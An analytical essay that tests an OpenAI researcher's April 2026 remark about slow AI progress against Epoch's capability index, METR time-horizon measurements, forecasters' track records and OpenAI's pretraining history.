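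The two analyses also seem to disagree about when the change happened, probably because Epoch's earlier method required its two trend lines to meet. That method put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models arrived in September. If scores jumped in September and then rose more steeply, lines that have to meet can't reproduce the jump, so the fitted bend comes too early. On the September update's figures, the steeper line, extended backwards, crosses the shallower one in about February 2024, when no reasoning model was on sale. So the pace probably changed in September 2024, and the first five months of Pachocki's two years belong to the slower period.

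### GPT-4's long lead

During that slower period, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days by Epoch AI's calculation, from its release by OpenAI on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it on 29 February 2024. When Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding in July 2026, seventeen models had since taken the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. The next-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days.

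The figures depend on counting any increase, however small, as a change of leader. On Epoch's September scores, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, which is far inside the margin of error, so GPT-4 arguably had no clear successor until later in 2024. In the eighteen months between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, the top score rose by less than four points, or about two and a half points a year. Models did become cheaper and faster, which the index doesn't measure, but the best chatbot in August 2024 was only slightly more capable than the best in March 2023.

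So there was a slow stretch, and someone could easily remember it in April 2026. How much of it falls within the period he described depends on which version of the remark is correct. If he said "the last two years", only the final five months of the slow stretch count. If he said "the last few years" and meant three, nearly all of it counts, and progress was close to flat for almost half of that period.

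Even over those three years, the top score rose by 35.5 points, or nearly 12 a year, compared with 8.3 a year in Epoch's estimate for the time before April 2024. But that estimate includes the flat year after GPT-4, so it doesn't fairly represent the years before those three. The only evidence for those earlier years is the small set of older models that Epoch added to its first analysis. The best model of December 2021 scored 109 and GPT-4 scored about 126, a rise of 13 points a year. Measured from GPT-3.5 in March 2022, which scored just under 119, the rate is only 7. Moving the starting point by three months nearly halves the rate because few of the early models have many benchmark results and their margins of error are often 20 points wide or more.

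Progress may therefore have been a little slower in the three years after GPT-4 than in the run-up to it. This is the only slowdown that the ECI data doesn't rule out, and the evidence for it comes from the worst data in the set. A different comparison by Epoch AI gives it little support, since it found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time.

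### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI capability by task length instead of abstract points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. The eight-hour tasks include rewriting a financial testing tool to run thirty times faster on a graphics chip.

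METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. Their attempts took more than 2,500 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For the 21 tasks without usable times, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

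Next, each model tried each task about eight times. As one would expect, models succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, and METR summarizes this with the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, b is the steepness of the curve for that model, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.

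A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

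Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Over those six years it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this rate more than any one model's horizon. If the set of tasks is too easy, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ratio between one model and the next hardly changes.

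METR's tests also showed signs that the pace had picked up. o3 was well above the long-run trend, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. In January 2026 METR moved to version 1.1 of the measure, which has about 230 tasks, including more long ones. On that version, the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days. Epoch's search for a turning point, applied to the older version, found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. That was a month after the first reasoning models, and it fits a change in September better than one in April.

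### From seven minutes to sixteen hours

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, its horizon was about seven minutes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR put the horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more. Sixteen hours is about 137 times as long as seven minutes, which amounts to about seven doublings in 23 months, or one about every three and a quarter months.

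At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have doubled a little over three times in these two years, and the best model of April 2026 would have had a horizon of about 70 minutes. Anyone who expected progress to follow the long-run trend would have found this period surprisingly fast.

Starting from GPT-4o makes the growth look somewhat faster than it was. GPT-4o was barely better on this measure than GPT-4 had been fourteen months earlier, the same lull that appears in the ECI. A month after GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached nearly 19 minutes on version 1.0. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaves fewer than six doublings in about 22 months, or about one every four months. That is close to METR's own estimate and still much faster than one every seven months.

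On 8 May, two weeks after the press call, METR added the Mythos Preview figure to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The page still gave no horizon for GPT-5.5. When Pachocki spoke, METR's highest published figure was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### How reliable the long horizons are

The warning reflects the limited length of METR's tasks. None is longer than 30 hours, according to METR's (2026) review of its own method, so a model with a horizon of 12 or 16 hours is near the edge of what they cover. Such a model fails few tasks, and a handful of results determines where the curve crosses 50%. METR estimated the horizon of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

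The review shows how much the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 changes under other reasonable choices. It falls from 12 hours to just over 7 when only the tasks that METR has kept private are counted. The drop comes mainly from excluding a few public research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them.

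Doing better on very short tasks can lower a model's measured horizon. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose times were overestimated, which raises the best models' horizons. A rough correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven and a half hours, though METR says it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. In METR (2026), a note on the limits of the measure, a main author on the original paper reports a colleague's concern that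 most of the longer tasks have no human times. If METR consistently misjudged their length, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

All this makes the 16-hour estimate very uncertain, but it only slightly weakens the comparison with the seven-month trend. If the true figure for Claude Mythos Preview were 8 hours, there would be six doublings instead of seven. At 4 hours, there would still be five doublings in 23 months, or one every four and a half months. Progress would match the old rate only if METR had overestimated the model's horizon by a factor of about fourteen while getting GPT-4o's right. None of the corrections in the review is nearly that large.

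Another limitation is that METR's tasks are much cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, have a clear goal, and are scored by a program. The people METR timed had also never seen the code before. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. If that ratio held more widely, a 16-hour horizon would be about one to three hours of work for someone who knew the project well.

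In the paper, models also do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that give little feedback or require the model to find information. For tasks in another field, operating a computer by looking at the screen, METR's note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

However, Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the messier and cleaner halves of their tasks, and METR's later work found similar exponential growth in other fields. A model can be much less useful than its time horizon implies and still be improving just as fast. The gap between clean tasks and real jobs is better evidence that practical results lagged behind the models than that the models themselves slowed down.

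### Whether the pace was still rising

The tests support a speed-up in 2024 much more strongly than they support Pachocki's claim that the pace was already rising in April 2026.

The top score on the ECI rose by 19.5 points in the year to April 2025 and by 14.6 in the year to April 2026. The smaller gain doesn't show that progress was slowing, because the first year included the sudden jump that came with reasoning models. But there is no sign that progress was speeding up either. The pace increased once and then stayed roughly the same, and Epoch describes the progress of reasoning models since September 2024 as linear.

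On METR's measure, progress was roughly steady when counted in doublings but sped up when counted in hours. The horizon doubled between three and four times in each of the two years. It grew by about an hour and three quarters in the first year and by about 14 hours in the second, because each doubling adds more hours than the one before. Someone who cares about how long a job he can hand to a machine will feel that progress is speeding up. Pachocki, who had just told a podcast that models would soon work alone for days, may have been thinking in those terms.

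METR's results also can't show whether the doubling was about to speed up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, fitted four growth curves to the same data and found that all four matched it equally well but gave very different forecasts. With steady doubling, the horizon would reach 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. With doubling that gradually speeds up, the range began in mid-2028. New results from longer tasks could separate the two, but METR was running out of tasks that the best models still failed. In February 2026, METR's *Progress Report* described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated.

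## How forecasts compared with events

Whether progress was surprisingly slow depends on what someone had expected. A 30-point gain on Epoch's index over two years is slow to someone who expected 40 and fast to someone who expected 16, roughly what the pre-2024 trend would have produced. Most people who wrote down forecasts for this period underestimated progress. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies and a few forecasters who thought AI might take over AI research by about 2027. Pachocki helps run OpenAI, so his surprise is less odd than it first seems.

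### Eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest comparison is by the writer Benjamin Todd. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts by AI experts, company leaders, superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events), the general public, and Todd himself. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that Todd joined in August 2025. He mostly compared each group's typical forecast with what happened.

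He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table gives the main numbers. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
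| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

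Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, so the typical member's forecasts for the two benchmarks were less accurate than his. He had not expected a FrontierMath score in the nineties until 2030.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen by two points, a forecast that it will rise by another two will soon be far too low.

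Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

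That result came after Pachocki's remark, though, as did a third of the period Todd covers, so the fairer comparison uses only what had happened by 23 April 2026. By then, models had already passed Todd's end-of-2026 forecasts for both benchmarks. When Pachocki called progress surprisingly slow, LEAP was surveying its panel of outsiders who regularly forecast AI progress. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in this survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

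But most of these forecasts were made in 2025, so they show that progress beat what people expected then. If progress fell short of what Pachocki expected, he had probably formed that expectation earlier.

The revenue result is also weaker evidence about capability than it looks. Revenue can rise because models improve, but also because more companies hear about them, suppliers have more computing power to sell, or prices change. It is still some evidence against the idea that the models improved but nobody found them useful. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd sees none.

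### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Todd's "almost everyone" leaves out a group whose forecasts were quite good. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on what they expected to happen by the end of 2025. The sample was far from random. Respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

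Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where a strong human solution scores 1, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real programming issues (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low for computer use (60%, 72.6%) and hacking contests (62%, 82%).

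This survey is probably the best available test of whether progress was "surprisingly slow" to people who already took AI seriously, because all of 2025 falls within Pachocki's two years. They would have had little reason to call the year either slow or fast. The survey somewhat overstates their accuracy on mathematics, though. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after that had a much easier question.

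Respondents badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch calculated that even starting from $6.4 billion, the growth of two to three times a year that many respondents assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion.

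Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the survey. In January 2026 she wrote on Planned Obsolescence, where she publishes her forecasts, that benchmark progress in 2025 had been somewhat slower than she predicted, while revenue had been much higher. She had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

Her new forecasts for 2026 soon proved wrong in the other direction. On 14 January the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, a rate that would give somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because the recent, faster trend might be real, she forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be above 15.

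In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" and raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She was persuaded because the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the test's 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a compiler from precise specifications, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

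Cotra also suggested that long horizons might grow faster than short ones because longer projects are easier to divide. A month-long project breaks down into pieces fairly well, but five people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If most large projects are bundles of jobs lasting a week or two, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might keep going on projects of almost any size. She doubted this would fully work, because people on a project also rely on a shared understanding of the whole that a list of tasks doesn't capture.

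By August she could score her ten predictions about particular tasks. In each of five areas, she had picked one task that she thought AI was about 80% likely to manage by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics and roughly on track in video. No AI had come close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests, which was one of the harder tasks. She admits that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. A list made up mostly of tasks like organizing a wedding might have shown much less progress.

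### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders predicted advances too early, which would make progress feel slow. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18. He calls this a small error, and it is small compared with the decades by which some researchers missed. But 18 months is three times as long as six, and someone who had planned around the shorter figure could easily have called the delay surprising.

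Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which is the kind of forecast Todd has in mind. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of prominent public predictions, marks it as missed. That verdict depends on what "join the workforce" means. OpenAI was already selling Codex to programmers in 2025, which a lenient judge might count. A stricter judge would want agents to have changed how much companies produce, and Greg Brockman dates the turning point for software to December 2025. If Brockman is right, Altman was off by a few months at most for programmers, and by longer for nearly everyone else.

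Pachocki's own May 2025 forecast about software arguably came true months late too. Neither miss is large enough to explain why he called several years of progress slow, and both forecasts covered only 2025. The looser expectation he recalled from 2023 would explain it better, but nobody can check how accurate it was.

Even a numerical prediction can be hard to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The Ledger marks this as missed too. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post published a year later, judged the prediction less harshly. Its writer had put it in his calendar expecting to laugh at it, but decided that Amodei had been wrong mainly in being too facile.

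*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, charitably read the claim as being about Anthropic's own code and took four and a half months as Amodei's central estimate. It noted that the prediction looks substantially worse as a claim about all professional software engineering. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to avoid the same ambiguity with a later Anthropic forecast. It listed the kinds of work that AI should be able to automate if Anthropic is right, and proposed July 2027 as the date to check.

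The choice of forecasts matters as much as the scoring. By September 2026 the Ledger had settled five predictions and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A collection of the boldest predictions will show people expecting too much of AI, while a panel of cautious forecasters will tend to show the opposite. Todd's account is more useful because it includes both kinds of forecaster, although he too chose which forecasts to discuss.

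### "AI 2027" and the lengthening of 2025

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has the most detailed public record of people changing their minds about the pace of AI. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over programming new AI systems and, during 2027, improves itself to superintelligence. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland.

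The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but many people took it as the group's firm prediction. The most likely year is different from the median, the date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think the event would probably take longer. When newspapers reported around the start of 2026 that the authors had pushed back their forecast, some compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

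The median forecasts did change, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists them. They are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both men shortened their forecasts by a year and a half in April 2026, and the last row subtracts that amount.

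| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between January 2024 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast date for AGI about three and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years earlier. They worked together and saw much the same evidence, but they began with different expectations. Kokotajlo had expected AGI very soon, so progress over the period fell short of his forecast, while Lifland had expected it much later.

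Kokotajlo's record is the closest evidence of what Pachocki may have felt. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and held to a forecast of 2027 from that December until January 2025. He then moved to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing the real job, though he thought "the pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions too. In November 2025 he wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. Lifland lengthened his own forecast that year after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. These forecasts show that a well-informed person who had worked at OpenAI could sincerely find those two years slow, but they don't show what Pachocki expected.

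The group also measured how far events lagged behind the scenario. If "AI 2027" predicted that a benchmark score would take six months to reach and it took nine, progress on that measure ran at two-thirds of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65% of what was predicted, averaging within categories first. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

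By 2 April, three weeks before the press call, the group had changed direction and shortened its timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described progress in agents that write software as "faster than we expected over the last 3-5 months". Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Both had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

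An attentive forecaster could therefore have said in April 2026, much as Pachocki did, that progress had been slower than expected over the last few years but faster than expected over the last few months.

### Forecasting from the speed of programmers

In August the group tried a method that relies less on time horizons. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the useful quantity is the uplift minus 1, and the group assumes that this doubles at a steady rate:

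months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

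The starting figure for uplift is the weak point because the evidence for it varies so much. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic employees reported 4 in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2029 if current uplift is 1.2 and in about September 2027 if it is 4. After also weighing other methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Brendan Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. The difference of about 20 months between the two uplift scenarios is nearly as long as the gap between the earliest and latest of these medians. Lifland also gave a one in ten chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

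The update also raised the estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting the figure at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### The November revision

On 10 November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In November they also gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI would beat top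 experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Their largest reason was a study of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Anthropic keeps its own index of many benchmarks, similar to Epoch's. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

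METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration came from AI doing research, rather than from more staff, better data or more computing power. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above it, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues use that figure. They point out that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so faster staff speed up overall progress by a smaller factor.

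In August, the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. The speedup figure put actual progress about five months ahead of "AI 2027", after a year and a half of mostly running behind it.

The estimate is fragile. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the benchmarks were, the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to 凤凰网. If AI's share is still guessed at 80%, its own contribution would be anywhere from 1.08 to about 2.5 times. If the share were half, METR's central estimate would give 1.45 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. The missing material includes the support for METR's view that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The revised forecast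 therefore rests heavily on one unverifiable report about one company. It was also published quickly, with a warning about possible modelling errors.

The dates matter more to Pachocki's remark than the exact multiple. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's slower comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. That covers the first year and a half of the two years before the press call. If METR is right, progress at OpenAI's closest rival had already sped up by April 2026, which fits Pachocki's statement that progress in general had. Epoch's public scores showed no clear increase in pace, but METR looked at internal models, which may explain the difference.

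AI's contribution to the speed-up was probably still small at that point. METR thought other causes had likely contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025, and one version of Lifland and colleagues' model assumes that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026. If so, most of the feedback loop Pachocki was counting on came after he spoke.

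## What OpenAI's training record suggests about the slowness

On the press call, Pachocki gave no cause for the slow years or for the faster ones he expected. OpenAI's training record suggests one that would explain both. For a year and a half after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, most of the company's best models were probably the same base model with more and more training on top. OpenAI released only one much larger base model in that time, GPT-4.5, and it disappointed people. Test scores still rose quickly, because RL was new and took little compute. But someone who had expected every generation to start from a far bigger base model would have seen that plan fall behind schedule, and could have taken GPT-5.5 as a sign that it had resumed.

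### Why RL depends on the base model

Pretraining largely determines what a model knows and how well it generalizes to new material. RL then trains it to use that knowledge on long problems. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who co-leads an OpenAI team working on the later stages of training, compares pretraining to a library. The books are all there, but most people would rather talk to an expert who has read them, and the later stages are meant to produce that expert.

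RL can only strengthen successful attempts, so the model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and each round of training makes 64 attempts. Fewer than 1% of rounds will contain a success, and nearly all of the computation will be wasted. If a better base model solves the same problem once in 100 attempts, 47% of rounds will contain one. Both models fail at least 99% of the time, so they would look almost equally bad on a test, but RL could quickly improve only the second.

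Dubois says most researchers, including him, thought until about two years earlier that RL was too finicky to be practical. It started to work once models had learned enough from pretraining. Greg Brockman made a related argument three weeks before the launch, in a podcast interview transcribed in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026). He said the stages of training multiply each other because a better base model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes while it practises.

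A larger base model can also make reasoning more efficient. According to Dubois, larger models usually need to write fewer steps before they answer because they do more computation for each word. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 used significantly less text than GPT-5.4 to complete the same Codex tasks. That is consistent with Dubois's explanation, though better RL could have had the same effect.

### What ten times the compute buys

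Researchers judge pretraining by the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls as training compute grows, roughly according to this relation:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large C became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to experiments. The second term is the reducible part of the loss, which more compute can remove.

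If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving the reducible part would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. A small cut can still be valuable because it might raise a model's success rate from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 100, but the relation predicts only the loss, not which abilities will appear.

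OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That stopped after GPT-4. Over the next two and a half years, most of the best models from any company used less than three times GPT-4's compute. With b = 0.05, a threefold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 5%. Meanwhile, the compute used in the very largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. Over two and a half years, that is a 56-fold increase, which cuts the reducible loss by about 18%.

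These percentages leave out better data and better algorithms, which can lower the loss without extra compute. Still, someone who thought of progress mainly as bigger pretraining runs would have found the period after GPT-4 slow, and Pachocki had led GPT-4's development.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI publishes little about how it builds its models, so parts of the sequence are guesswork. The last column gives the basis for each entry.

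| Model | Released | Base model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | New | Confirmed |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | New | Reported |
| o1, o3 | September 2024, April 2025 | GPT-4o's | Reported |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | New, much larger | Confirmed |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | August, November 2025 | Probably GPT-4o's | Inferred |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Improved, possibly new | Improvement confirmed, the rest inferred |
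| GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | February, March 2026 | Probably GPT-5.2's | Inferred |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | New | Confirmed |

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 among the models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. A common outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25. To keep up the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

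OpenAI got a large improvement without anything close to that. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o. It also noted that AI companies were spending little on RL compared with pretraining, despite the gains.

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to continue the old way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the total would be between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26, or between 6 and 29 times the common estimate for GPT-4. The range is too wide, because it pairs the fewest chips with the shortest run and the most chips with the longest, but it is consistent with OpenAI's goal. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that they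 were "aiming for another 10x jump".

GPT-4.5 seems to have been about as good as its extra compute should have made it. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Extrapolating from that trend, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 matched or slightly beat the score expected from ten times GPT-4's compute. This is only rough support, because it assumes that the trend in one company's models carries over to another's, but it suggests that a tenfold increase in compute improves a model less than many people had hoped.

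GPT-4.5 was also expensive for developers. By Lockwood's figures, it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input text and ten times as much for output text. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and had regarded this as "a big disaster".

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT trained with less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI explains the choice with rough figures. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, the new reinforcement learning (RL) methods could produce an equally good model with about $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

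OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time, the chips for experiments and the training data to do so under pressure from competitors. Epoch also thinks GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt at GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 21 months after that date, and was not the very large model they had expected.

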